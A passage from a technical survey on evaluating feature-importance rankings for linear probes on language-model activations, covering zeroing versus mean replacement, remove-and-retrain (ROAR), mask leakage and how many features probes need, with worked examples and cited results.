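A retrained probe with a free constant $b$ can correct the shift by choosing a new value for $b$. If every name gets the same mask, such a probe performs equally well whether a deleted feature is always zero or always 10. The formula that Wang and colleagues print has no constant, so unless they centred the data first, zeroing could also have removed features that the probe was using as a substitute for one. Subtracting each feature's average before fitting the probe avoids this problem, because zero is then the average.

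If each name has its own mask, the shift also differs from name to name, so zeroing can change the order of the predictions.

### What the same mask does to the model

The effect on $\psi$ is harder to predict because $\psi$ is not linear, which matters when a researcher checks the ranking by deleting features while the model runs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model's components. Mean replacement has a clearer meaning. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that it deletes information that varies across the chosen texts and preserves information that is constant.

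The difference can be enormous. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, studied the few values in a hidden vector that exceed 100 and are at least 1,000 times the median. They replaced these values at the layer where they first appear and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the results included:

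| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |

Zeroing a handful of values in the two Llama models destroyed their ability to predict text, but setting those values to their averages had no measurable effect. The models depend on these values being large, not on their varying, so they are real examples of near-constant features that $\psi$ relies on but that cannot help a probe tell names apart. Such values usually occur at the first token, at punctuation and at words with little meaning, so a probe that reads the last token of a name may rarely read one.

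In less extreme cases, results are mixed on whether zeroing does more damage than mean replacement. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more attention heads and MLP blocks to maintain performance when it replaced the others with zeros than when it used averages. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage than mean replacement in image networks trained on CIFAR-10. The replacement value also affects which importance scores look best. In their work on Matryoshka attribution, Arora and colleagues found that gradient methods that did well when deleted values were replaced with values from another input did not do nearly as well with zeros.

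For coordinates, the average is usually the safer replacement. The researcher should use the same replacement for the model and the probe, because otherwise a feature might look important to only one of them just because the deletions differed. For SAE latents, zero is more natural, since most latents are already zero for any given text.

### A worked example: information spread over every feature

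Even with the right replacement value, $R^2$ can fall a long way without much loss of information. To see why, suppose the target $y$ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and each of $d$ features carries a faint copy of it:

$$h_i = s\,y + e_i$$

The noise terms $e_i$ also have mean 0 and variance 1, and are independent of $y$ and of each other. Let $d s^2 = 99$. With 4,096 features, $s$ is about 0.16, and each feature on its own accounts for about 2.4% of the variation in $y$. Assume there is enough training data to find the best weights and that the ridge penalty is negligible.

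First, **retrain the probe on $k$ features**. They are all equally informative, so the best probe gives them equal weights, and only their sum matters:

$$\sum_{i \in K} h_i = k s\, y + \sum_{i \in K} e_i$$

This sum has a variance of $k^2 s^2 + k$ and a covariance of $ks$ with $y$. The $R^2$ of the best linear prediction is the squared covariance divided by the variance of the sum (and by the variance of $y$, which is 1). Writing $a = k s^2$,

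$$R^2_{\text{retrained}} = \frac{k^2 s^2}{k^2 s^2 + k} = \frac{a}{a + 1}$$

With all the features, $a = 99$ and $R^2 = 99/100 = 0.99$. With any 20% of them, $a = 19.8$ and $R^2 = 19.8/20.8 = 0.95$. Deleting 80% of the features lowers the retrained probe's $R^2$ by only 0.04.

Now **keep the original probe**. Its weight on each feature is the covariance divided by the variance for the full sum:

$$w = \frac{d s}{d^2 s^2 + d} = \frac{s}{d s^2 + 1} = \frac{s}{100}$$

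After masking, it predicts

$$\hat{y} = \frac{s}{100} \sum_{i \in K} h_i = \frac{a}{100}\, y + \frac{s}{100} \sum_{i \in K} e_i$$

The noise in this prediction has a variance of $k s^2 / 100^2 = a / 10{,}000$. The prediction also misses a share $1 - a/100$ of $y$ itself, so

$$R^2_{\text{fixed}} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{a}{100}\right)^2 - \frac{a}{10{,}000}$$

With 20% of the features, this is $1 - 0.802^2 - 0.002 = 0.35$. (Ignoring the noise gives approximately the same value, $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$.) The original probe has lost nearly two-thirds of its $R^2$ on the same features that gave the retrained probe 0.95.

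The reason is shrinkage. The full probe adds up thousands of small contributions, and masking removes four-fifths of them, so the predictions end up about a fifth as far from the average as they should be. For someone who died 1,000 years after the average death year, the full probe predicts about 990 years after it. The masked probe predicts only 198 years after it, and the retrained probe 952. But masking shrinks everyone's prediction by about the same factor, so their order hardly changes. The correlation between the masked predictions and $y$ is

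$$\sqrt{\frac{a}{a + 1}} = \sqrt{\frac{19.8}{20.8}} = 0.98$$

In this example, retraining only multiplied the masked probe's predictions by about 4.8, so the retrained probe has the same correlation.

The same formulas give the scores at other retained fractions:

| Features kept | $R^2$, retrained probe | $R^2$, original probe | Correlation with $y$, either probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
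| 80% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

A low $R^2$ from remove and test therefore does not prove that the deleted features held most of the information, so researchers should always report a correlation beside it. They can also fit only a slope and a constant to the masked predictions. If this restores $R^2$, the mask had mainly shrunk or shifted the predictions.

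Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. For the names whose death years the model gave most consistently, their original probe needed only the top 5% of features to come close to the full vector's rank correlation, but the top 20% to come close to its $R^2$. For the least consistent names, it needed 10% and 40%. Shrinkage would produce this gap between the two measures, and so would the constant shift caused by deleting features by setting them to zero, as they did.

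In this example, the probe would pass low-first deletion under any ranking of the features, even a meaningless one, because the information is so spread out that the scores depend only on how many features remain. If the model used only a tenth of the features, a correct ranking would put those at the top, and a retrained probe would get 0.95 from the top 20%. But it would also get 0.95 from the bottom 20% or a random 20%. The informative measure is how much better the probe does with the model's top features than with a random set of equal size, which is zero here.

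Real networks can come close to this. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) fitted linear probes to a random 20% of the neurons in the next-to-last layer of an image network. On CIFAR-10, these probes came within 5% of the accuracy of probes fitted to the whole layer. Different random sets of neurons gave very similar results.

A probe can also still score well after random deletion because the deletion removes harmful dimensions along with helpful ones, so part of the loss cancels out. A good score on a random subset therefore does not prove that each subset holds its own copy of the information. Takeshita and colleagues randomly removed half the dimensions from the vectors of six text encoders and lost less than 10% of performance on retrieval and classification tasks. They found that many dimensions were slightly harmful. In one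 encoder with 1,024 dimensions, removing any one of 430 of them improved the average classification score. They also tested whether correlations between dimensions explained the small loss and found no clear relationship.

### The same information in one feature

If the whole signal is instead in a single feature, $h_1 = \sqrt{99}\,y + e_1$, and all the others are noise, the full probe again has an $R^2$ of 0.99. Its score is therefore the same as before, but its weights are different because only $w_1$ is nonzero.

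Both tests now give all-or-nothing results. The original and retrained probes both score 0.99 if the mask keeps $h_1$ and 0 if it removes it, because without $h_1$ they can only predict the average. A random 20% of the features includes $h_1$ one time in five, so the average score over many random sets is about 0.2, even though no single set scores close to that. A researcher who runs only one random control could reach opposite conclusions depending on which features were selected. Random controls therefore need many repetitions, and the spread of the scores is as important as their average.

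The same luck can affect the model's ranking. If the model ignores $h_1$ and the feature's importance score is noise, $h_1$ still has a one-in-five chance of landing in the top 20%, where the probe would then pass with a perfect score. At a retained fraction of 1%, the chance is one in a hundred. Small retained fractions therefore make the test much stricter here, but in the spread-out case even they may not distinguish a good ranking from a random one. High-first deletion also helps. If $h_1$ is at the top of the model's ranking, deleting it alone takes both probes from 0.99 to 0. In the spread-out case, deleting the top 20% leaves a retrained probe at 0.99 and the original at 0.95.

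Most real vectors probably lie between these extremes, so a researcher needs the whole curve of scores against retained fraction, for both orders and for random sets. Even then, the researcher must still infer whether a surviving probe and the model rely on the same features.

### A monitor for tool use

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, applied a version of remove and test to a monitor for AI agents. AI agents are language models that work in steps and can call external tools, for example to look up a company's balance sheet. Before each step, the monitor uses the model's activations to predict whether the step requires a tool, so that it can warn of a missed or unnecessary call. Its probe is a logistic classifier, which turns a weighted sum of SAE latents into a probability. The probe classified 75.3% of test steps correctly for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Google's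 Gemma 3 27B. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate (81.8% and 81.0%), but Tatsat and Shater preferred latents because people can inspect and label them.

To find out which latents the monitor depended on, they set the highest-ranked ones to zero and ran the unchanged probe again. They did this on ten test steps per model and counted how often the prediction flipped between "tool" and "no tool":

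| Model | Latents zeroed | Predictions flipped | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5 | 3 of 10 | 0.236 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.431 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | 4 of 10 | 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 0 of 10 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 0 of 10 | 0.058 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 200 | 1 of 10 | 0.146 |

Zeroing randomly chosen latents had a negligible effect. The two probes started with 200 and 2,000 selected latents, so the last row for each model shows the effect of removing the same share, 10%. Removing them flipped four predictions for GPT-OSS and one for Gemma, which suggests that the Gemma probe spreads its reliance over more latents. But with only ten steps per model, the difference could easily be due to chance.

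For GPT-OSS, zeroing 20 latents changed the probability less than zeroing 10. If the 20 include the same 10, some of the added latents must have been pushing predictions in the opposite direction, so zeroing them partly reversed the first change. The formula for a masked linear probe allows this cancellation, so a small total effect can result from large individual effects that offset each other.

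Tatsat and Shater selected latents for the probe by how well each one separated steps that needed a tool from steps that did not, and they deleted the highest-ranked latents first. Because this ranking doesn't use the model's answer, the experiment shows which latents the monitor relies on, and they limit their claim to that. They say that testing whether the same latents control the model's decision to call a tool would require changing them while the model generates its action, which they leave to future work.

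## What retraining corrects and what errors it adds

Remove and retrain began as a way to evaluate rankings of pixels by importance. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues called it ROAR and used it to compare 18 methods of scoring how much each pixel matters to an image classifier. For each method, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trained networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measured accuracy on the altered test images. A better ranking should cause a larger drop in accuracy. They made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

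### Why masked inputs call for retraining

If a network trained on intact photographs loses accuracy when most of the pixels are blanked out, the cause could be the missing information or the unfamiliar input. To separate the two, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, and trained new networks on the masked images. The original network classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly, but only 0.5% of masked ones. The new networks classified 63.53% of masked test images correctly. More than four-fifths of the original network's loss therefore came from the unfamiliar input, because a new network could recover that much from the remaining tenth of the pixels. For this reason, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts ROAR, the remove-and-retrain method, among the more defensible tests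 of a feature ranking, despite the computation it requires.

Unfamiliar inputs affect a linear probe more simply. Some of the loss comes only from a change of scale, which refitting corrects, as in the worked example. But refitting can also move weight from one feature to another, and then the new probe no longer relies on the same features as the old one.

### The sixteen-feature test

Hooker and colleagues checked their method on artificial data for which they knew the correct ranking. Each example has 16 features:

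$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

The label is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only the first four features depend on $z$. All sixteen features contain $\eta$, a random number independent of the label, in different amounts given by $\mathbf{d}$. Each feature also has a little noise of its own, given by $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$.

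In one experiment, a linear model was fitted by least squares and features were deleted in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one.

For a ranking that is supposed to find informative features, that early fall is an error. For a probe, it may be a genuine finding. The signal $z$ is about ten times weaker than $\eta$, so a linear model has to cancel $\eta$ out, and features that contain almost nothing but $\eta$ are useful for that. A smaller example makes this visible. Take three features:

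$$h_1 = z + \eta, \qquad h_2 = z + 2\eta, \qquad h_3 = \eta$$

If each also has a tiny amount of independent noise, least squares finds the smallest weights that recover $z$, which gives $h_1 - h_3$. Deleting $h_3$ leaves the original probe with $z + \eta$, which could be almost useless if $\eta$ is large. A refitted probe uses $2h_1 - h_2$, which again equals $z$.

Retraining correctly shows that the other two features can supply all the information about $z$ that was in the deleted feature $h_3$. But the retrained score does not show that the original probe relied on $h_3$.

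### What a drop means, and what no drop means

Hooker and colleagues compare every result with random deletion. If deleting the top-ranked inputs lowers the retrained network's accuracy more than random deletion does, those inputs were very likely informative to the original network, and the ranking is probably good. If accuracy does not fall, either the original network did not use the deleted inputs or other inputs hold the same information. In the second case, accuracy may stay level until the last copy is deleted. They therefore recommend measuring at several levels of deletion and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

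Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, are less optimistic about redundancy and regard a result with no drop in accuracy as inconclusive. Suppose a model classifies the review "The movie is great. I really liked it" by using the word "great", and the importance ranking correctly puts that word first. A model retrained with "great" masked can use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high even though the ranking was right.

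One remedy is to compute a new ranking from the retrained model after each round of deletion. The new model relies on "liked", so that word ranks first and is deleted next. When features in the sixteen-feature data were ranked by a linear model's weights, this recursive version matched the ideal deletion order, while the ordinary version did worse. On medical records about diabetes, which contain many redundancies, only the recursive version could show that ranking by gradients was better than chance.

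This remedy does not transfer well to probes. It works because each new network learns to use the second copy, which then shows up in the new importance scores. When a researcher refits only a probe, $\psi$ stays the same, so if $\psi$ never uses the second copy, that copy will keep an importance score of zero however many times the researcher recomputes the ranking. Computing the scores from the refitted probe would reveal the copy, but the ranking would then describe the probe instead of the model.

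Features can also be redundant without being exact copies. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applied ROAR to a model that predicts a number, which is closer to a death-year probe than an image classifier is. It raises the possibility that a combination of the remaining predictors could replace most of the deleted ones, which would prevent a large loss of accuracy. In the three-feature example, $2h_1 - h_2$ replaces $h_1 - h_3$ in this way.

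### Refitting a probe instead of a network

Refitting a probe takes so little compute that *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends it even after deleting a single direction. Refitting also leaves the language model unchanged, whereas ROAR trains a new network to replace the one that the ranking describes.

But the ranking and the score now come from different systems. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that even in ROAR, the network they score is not the one whose importance scores they computed, but the two networks have the same architecture and learn the same task from versions of the same data. Here, the death-year probe is a linear regression, while the ranking comes from $\psi$, which in Llama 3.1 8B consists of several transformer layers. If a refitted probe does badly without the model's top features, those features held information about death years that a linear probe could not get elsewhere.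 If it does well, there are more possible explanations than in ROAR. The ranking may be wrong, the information may be redundant, or $\psi$ may use the top features in a nonlinear way that no linear probe could have read.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that a similar mismatch distorts ROAR itself. Importance scores reflect what the network learned to use, whereas retrained accuracy reflects what information is left in the data. A trained network may not use every relevant feature, so even if a ranking correctly identifies the features the network uses, removing them can leave plenty for a new network to learn from.

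Deleting features in order of signed score, highest first, removes those that most support the answer and leaves those that count most against it. In image classification, a feature that counts against one class is often evidence for another, so the remaining features are still informative. This could help explain the best-known result from ROAR, in which gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than random deletion, and often did worse. Cai and colleagues found the same for three gradient methods with 90% of pixels removed. When they kept the top-ranked pixels and deleted the rest, integrated gradients consistently came first, as they had expected from theory.

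A supplementary result from Hooker and colleagues fits this explanation. Squaring the scores, which removes their signs, raised the same basic methods from below random to slightly above it. The effect may be weaker in regression, since *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* found that deleting features by signed score worked nearly as well as deleting them by absolute score.

Researchers agree less about low-first deletion with retraining. Hooker and colleagues tried it under the name "keep and retrain" and found that it barely separated good rankings from bad ones, because every method preserved accuracy about equally well. Cai and colleagues prefer it because it tests whether the ranking found features that influence the model, without requiring the ranking to find every informative feature in the data. Both points can be right, since low-first deletion does not penalise a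 ranking for missing redundant copies but is also easy to pass. Random controls are therefore essential.

Cai and colleagues also tested a variant that freezes the hidden layers and refits only the final classification layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, it was 100 times faster than full retraining. They argue that it stays closer to the original model because the frozen layers cannot learn to use features they had ignored. This is the closest method in this literature to refitting a probe, but it differs in two ways. First, Cai and colleagues mask pixels, so the masked input passes through the frozen layers before it reaches the layer they refit. Second, that layer is part of the model they are explaining, whereas a probe is separate from the model.

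### Better scores from less information

ROAR is supposed to give better scores to rankings that reflect the model more accurately. Song, Cha and Seo (2026) proved in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a ranking can get a better score by losing all its information about the model.

Their counterexample has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which are independent coin flips with values 0 and 1. The label is $Y = X_1$, so $X_2$ is useless for predicting it. Suppose there are two equally likely cases, one where the model relies on $X_1$ and one where it relies on $X_2$. An accurate ranking gives a score of 2 to the feature the model relies on and 1 to the other. Now delete the top-ranked feature and retrain:

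- If the model relies on $X_1$, the new model sees only $X_2$ and can do no better than guessing, at 50%.
- If the model relies on $X_2$, the new model still sees $X_1$ and gets 100%.

The average is 75%. Next, take the two importance scores, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and replace them with

$$\tilde{A}_1 = A_1 + A_2, \qquad \tilde{A}_2 = A_1 + A_2 - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The sum is 3 in both cases, so the new scores are always 3 and $3 - \varepsilon$. They are the same whichever feature the model relies on, which means that they contain no information about the model. But they always put $X_1$ first, so deleting the top feature always leaves $X_2$, and retrained accuracy is 50% every time. Lower accuracy counts as better in ROAR, so the empty ranking beats the accurate one.

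The same thing happens in low-first deletion. If the researcher keeps only the top-ranked feature, the accurate ranking gives 100% in one case and 50% in the other. The empty ranking always keeps $X_1$ and gives 100%, the better result in this version of the test.

The example is extreme for ROAR, because no competent classifier would rely on $X_2$ here, but it is less extreme when a probe supplies the score. $\psi$ might well compute its answer from features that a linear probe decodes poorly, while features that $\psi$ does not use encode the death year in a form that a linear probe can decode easily. An accurate ranking of the features $\psi$ uses would then score worse than a ranking that happened to place the easily decoded features higher.

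Song and colleagues then looked for the effect in practice by smoothing importance maps for images, either with a Gaussian blur or by replacing each score with the highest score nearby (max-pooling). Neither operation uses the model, the image or the label, so by the data processing inequality, neither can add information about the model. They compared smoothed and unsmoothed maps across three image collections, nine kinds of map and three levels of deletion, making 81 comparisons. The table shows how many of these comparisons had a better score after smoothing. ROAD is the version by Rong and colleagues that fills in deleted pixels from their neighbours.

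| Benchmark | Max-pooling | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

The counts measure how consistent the effect is but not its size, and some of the individual differences were small. A likely cause is that smoothing makes the deleted pixels clump together. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a new network can compensate for scattered gaps more easily than for one large hole. In a test on photographs of 200 bird species that used no pixel ranking, retrained accuracy was 62% after deleting a random 90% of pixels, but 5% after deleting a single random rectangle of the same total area. Across the methods compared, the smoothness of the map accounted for 82–95% of the variation in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and the level of deletion.

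The blur results concern images, and Song and colleagues caution that the bias may take other forms elsewhere. Coordinates in a hidden vector have no neighbours to blur into. The nearest equivalent would be a method that happens to rank correlated coordinates next to each other, so that all copies of some information are removed together. The two-feature proof doesn't depend on images, so a good score after retraining isn't enough to show that a ranking of hidden features is correct either.

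Random controls do not solve this problem, because the empty ranking in the proof is not random. A stricter control is a sensible ranking that does not use the model. Hooker and colleagues included one, an edge detector, and the basic gradient methods did no better. For a probe, a researcher could rank coordinates by how much they vary across the training names. If the refitted probe does as well on those coordinates as on the features that matter most to $\psi$, its score is weak evidence about $\psi$.

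### Mask leakage

Retraining also adds an error that cannot arise in the same way with a fixed probe. If every example has its own mask, the new model can learn to read the answer from the pattern of deletions. Rong and colleagues, who first analysed this in ROAR, illustrate it with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good ranking puts the object's pixels first, so deletion leaves a blank patch where the object was. The retrained network can classify the image from the patch's position alone, so its accuracy stays high and the good ranking gets a bad score.

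They write the information that the masked image $x'$ carries about the class $C$ as

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

where $M$ is the mask and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixel values add for someone who already knows the mask. The second is what the mask reveals on its own. The third is what the mask would still reveal to someone who has the masked image. If every deleted pixel has the same conspicuous value, the masked image shows exactly where the mask is, so the third term is zero and everything the mask reveals counts towards the score.

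The leak can be very large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for CIFAR-10 images, as patterns of zeros and ones with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that trains two networks together, one to select the important pixels and one to classify the image from the selection. When the first network could select only one pixel from each handwritten digit, the second still classified 96% of digits correctly. This is possible because the first network can encode the answer in the pixel's position, even though one pixel's value cannot identify a digit.

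ROAR gave each image its own mask and filled the gaps with a fixed colour, so the masks' shapes may have leaked information about the class and distorted its comparison of ranking methods. This does not affect the comparison between 0.5% and 63.53%, because random masks contain no information about the class.

In a probe test, a mask chosen separately for each name can leak the model's answer to the probe, because the importance scores for a name depend on $\psi$'s output for that name. A coordinate that equals 10 for every historical figure, as in the earlier example, holds no information about death years. But if it ranks highly only when the model gives a date after 1500, a mask that keeps high-ranking features and sets the rest to zero turns it into a label, 10 for late dates and 0 for early ones. A refitted probe would use this label, and the researcher might conclude that the probe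 and the model share the feature, even though it was useless to the probe before masking.

Replacing deleted features with their averages closes this leak, since the coordinate would then be 10 either way. It does not close every leak, and it may not help much with nonlinear probes. The CIFAR-10 masks leaked even though Rong and colleagues filled the masked pixels with average values, because a network can learn to recognise a value that recurs exactly.

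### Preventing and detecting the leak

The simplest protection is to use one mask for every name. The researcher averages the absolute importance scores over the training names, keeps the top-ranked features, and applies the same mask to all training and test vectors. Because the mask never changes, it carries no information about the name, so $I(C; M)$ is zero. However, the mask may remove features that matter for only a few names.

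If the masks have to differ, the researcher can fit a baseline probe to the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did with images. For each name, the baseline's input is a list of 4,096 ones and zeros showing which features were kept. If it predicts death years nearly as well as the probe refitted to the masked vectors, the refitted probe's score is no evidence that the values of the kept features matter.

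A poor baseline score does not rule out leakage, because the mask and the values can leak the answer together. Suppose a feature is randomly +1 or −1, regardless of the year of death, but +1 pushes the model towards late dates and −1 towards early ones. A ranking by signed score keeps the feature when it supports the model's answer. If the model's answers are right, the feature is kept for late deaths only when it is +1, and for early deaths only when it is −1. Otherwise its average, 0, replaces it.

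The mask alone reveals nothing, since the feature survives half the time in both groups. But every surviving +1 now means a late death and every −1 an early one. With $k$ independent features of this kind and equal numbers of early and late deaths, a refitted linear probe that predicts which group a person belongs to has

$$R^2 = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

Ten such features give an $R^2$ of 0.91 after masking, although they had no predictive value before it. Ranking by absolute score would prevent this version of the leak, and using a single mask for all names prevents it under any ranking.

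Jethani and colleagues propose another way to handle masks that differ between examples. They train the evaluating model on random masks, which keep each feature with probability one half, and then test it on the masks chosen by the ranking. Random masks don't depend on the answer, so the model can't learn to infer the answer from which features are missing. This works best with a flexible model, because the right weights depend on which features are present. In the three-feature example, a linear probe needs a weight of 1 on $h_1$ when $h_2$ is missing and a weight of 2 when $h_3$ is missing, and no single set of weights can do both.

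## How many features have to be kept

Wang and colleagues used both deletion tests to measure how much of a hidden vector a probe needs. They ranked the 4,096 coordinates at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B with AttnLRP, set the least important ones to zero, and measured the death-year probe's scores as they kept fewer coordinates. With the top 30% of coordinates, about 1,230, the original probe had an $R^2$ similar to its score on the full vector. A refitted probe had a good fit with the top 20%, about 820.

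### What the two numbers rest on

The deletion tests are a small part of a study by Wang and colleagues, which asked whether probes work better where a model answers consistently. They tested six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters on six datasets from Gurnee and Tegmark, three about time (death years, release years of artworks and publication years of news headlines) and three about place (locations in New York City, the United States and the world). They asked each question roughly 20 times, sorted the items by the variance of the model's answers, and fitted a separate probe to each stretch of the sorted list. For death years on Llama 3.1 8B, the average variance and the probe's $R^2$ had a rank correlation of −0.98. Across the other datasets and models, the correlation ranged from −0.67 to −0.99, excluding two cases where the answers hardly varied.

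They suspected that the probe and the model do well or badly together because both rely on the same features, and ran the deletion tests to check. Fame could also explain this correlation. The model's training data probably contains far more about Washington than about a minor bishop, which would make the model's answers about Washington more consistent and his vector easier for the probe to read.

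Wang and colleagues used six datasets and six models in their correlation study, but they ran the deletion tests on only two related models because AttnLRP was designed for the smaller Llama models. In the second, a Llama 2 model (14 billion parameters according to the text, 13 billion according to a caption), the top 20% of coordinates were again enough after refitting.

The refitting test also used low-first deletion, since the plots show the share of important features preserved and the stated result is about keeping the top 20%. The paper's description is confusing because it refers to "masking the important features", which would be high-first deletion.

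Wang and colleagues omit several details that affect the numbers. They call the scores "similar" or "comparable" without giving a tolerance, and they report no random control. They also don't specify, even in the appendices, whether all names had the same mask, so mask leakage could have made the 20% figure too low.

The 30% figure for the original probe is more informative than the refitted probe's 20%. In the earlier worked example, where every coordinate carries the same faint signal, keeping 30% of the coordinates would lower the original probe's $R^2$ from 0.99 to 0.50, and the probe would need about 78% of them to stay within 0.05 of its full score. The death-year probe needed far fewer, so the coordinates that AttnLRP ranks highly must account for a large share of its predictions. However, coordinates that vary a lot could rank highly for both the model and the probe, so a ranking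 by variance might have done just as well. The refitted probe's 20% is less surprising because any fifth of the coordinates in the worked example gives a refitted probe an $R^2$ of 0.95.

### Names that get inconsistent answers

Wang and colleagues also selected three groups of 5,000 historical figures with low, medium and high variance in the model's answers. They tested the same probe, fitted to the whole dataset, on each group. The table shows roughly how many top-ranked coordinates the probe needed to match its full-vector score.

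| Model's answers | Score to match | Share needed | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most consistent | Rank correlation | 5% | 205 |
| Most consistent | $R^2$ | 20% | 819 |
| Least consistent | Rank correlation | 10% | 410 |
| Least consistent | $R^2$ | 40% | 1,638 |

The least consistent group needed twice as many coordinates as the most consistent group on either score. The gap was wider for the release years of artworks, where the most consistent group needed 5% of coordinates to match the rank correlation and the least consistent needed 30%. Measuring inconsistency by entropy instead of variance gave the same pattern.

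They attribute this to different answers drawing on different features, which makes more features important in total. They support this with a result about the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights and so sets many of them to zero. Suppose only $s$ of $d$ features matter to the true relationship and there are $n$ training examples. Then, with high probability, the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most

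$$C\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{s \log d}{n}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ reflects the noise and $C$ is a constant. Doubling $s$, as in the step from 20% to 40%, raises this limit by a factor of about 1.4.

The formula does not fit the experiment well. The probe uses ridge regression, which rarely sets any weight to zero. More seriously, $s$ is the number of features that a linear rule for death years needs, whereas AttnLRP finds features that matter to $\psi$. Treating these two sets of features as the same assumes the overlap that the deletion tests are meant to detect. The formula also concerns how well a probe learns from its training data, so it cannot explain why the three groups, which share one probe, have different cut-offs.

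At least two other explanations are possible. One is that the answer the ranking explains is more likely to be wrong for an inconsistent name. The ranking is then a poorer guide to the features that predict the true year, so the probe needs more features even if the model's reliance is no more spread out.

The other possibility is that the groups have different ranges of death years. Suppose zeroing shifts every prediction by 100 years. This lowers $R^2$ by 0.04 in a group where death years have a standard deviation of 500 years, but by 0.25 where the standard deviation is 200. A group with a narrower range would therefore need more coordinates to recover. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a constant shift doesn't change the rank correlation, and the least consistent group also needed more coordinates to recover its rank correlation.

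A researcher could check this more directly, without the probe, by counting how many coordinates it takes to reach 90% of the total absolute relevance for each name, then comparing the groups. If the explanation is right, the count should be higher for names with inconsistent answers, especially when the researcher pools the relevances from several answers to the same question.

### Cut-offs in other experiments

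Other researchers have arrived at very different numbers. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, fitted probes to SAE latents for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They used 16 latents for probes meant to be easy to interpret and 128 for better performance. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, chose 256 or 296 latents, depending on the model, for probes that recognise relations between words, such as opposites. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, found that about ten neurons were enough for a probe to detect ungrammatical sentences well.

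Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* that it took more than a thousand features to account for 90% of a probe's attribution. The probe is a small neural network that reads the activations of Google's Gemma-2-2b-it after one of the model's answers is followed by the word "True" or "False". It predicts whether that word is right. The researchers measured attribution, each feature's contribution to the probe's output, with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs.

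| Experiment | Features | Ranked by | Number | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Coordinates at one layer | Importance to the model's answer | 820–1,230 of 4,096 | Probe scores about as well as on the full vector |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | SAE latents | Difference between the two classes' averages | 16 or 128 of 16,000 to 1 million | Ease of interpretation, or performance |
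| Diera and Scherp | SAE latents | Size of the probe's weight | 256 or 296 of 32,768 | 90% of the effect of 327 latents |
| Wang, Qiu and colleagues | Neurons from all layers | Selection by the lasso | About 10 | Smallest of four sizes tried |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Coordinates at one layer | Contribution to the probe's output | 1,200–1,330 of 2,304 | 90% of the total contribution |

Only the first ranking uses the model's answer. The others measure how widely a property is spread, or how many features a probe uses, and would be the same whatever $\psi$ computed from the vector.

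Comparing percentages does not help, because the totals differ so much. The ten neurons are 0.01% of the joined hidden states of all layers. A probe on 128 latents uses 0.8% of a dictionary of 16,000 but about 0.01% of a dictionary of a million. A number of latents also cannot be converted into a number of coordinates, because deleting a single latent can change every coordinate of the vector.

Kantamneni and colleagues' latent budgets are practical compromises. Performance kept improving as they used more latents, and a probe on 128 latents does not recover everything in the full vector. They also selected the best probing method for each task, and under ordinary conditions, adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score.

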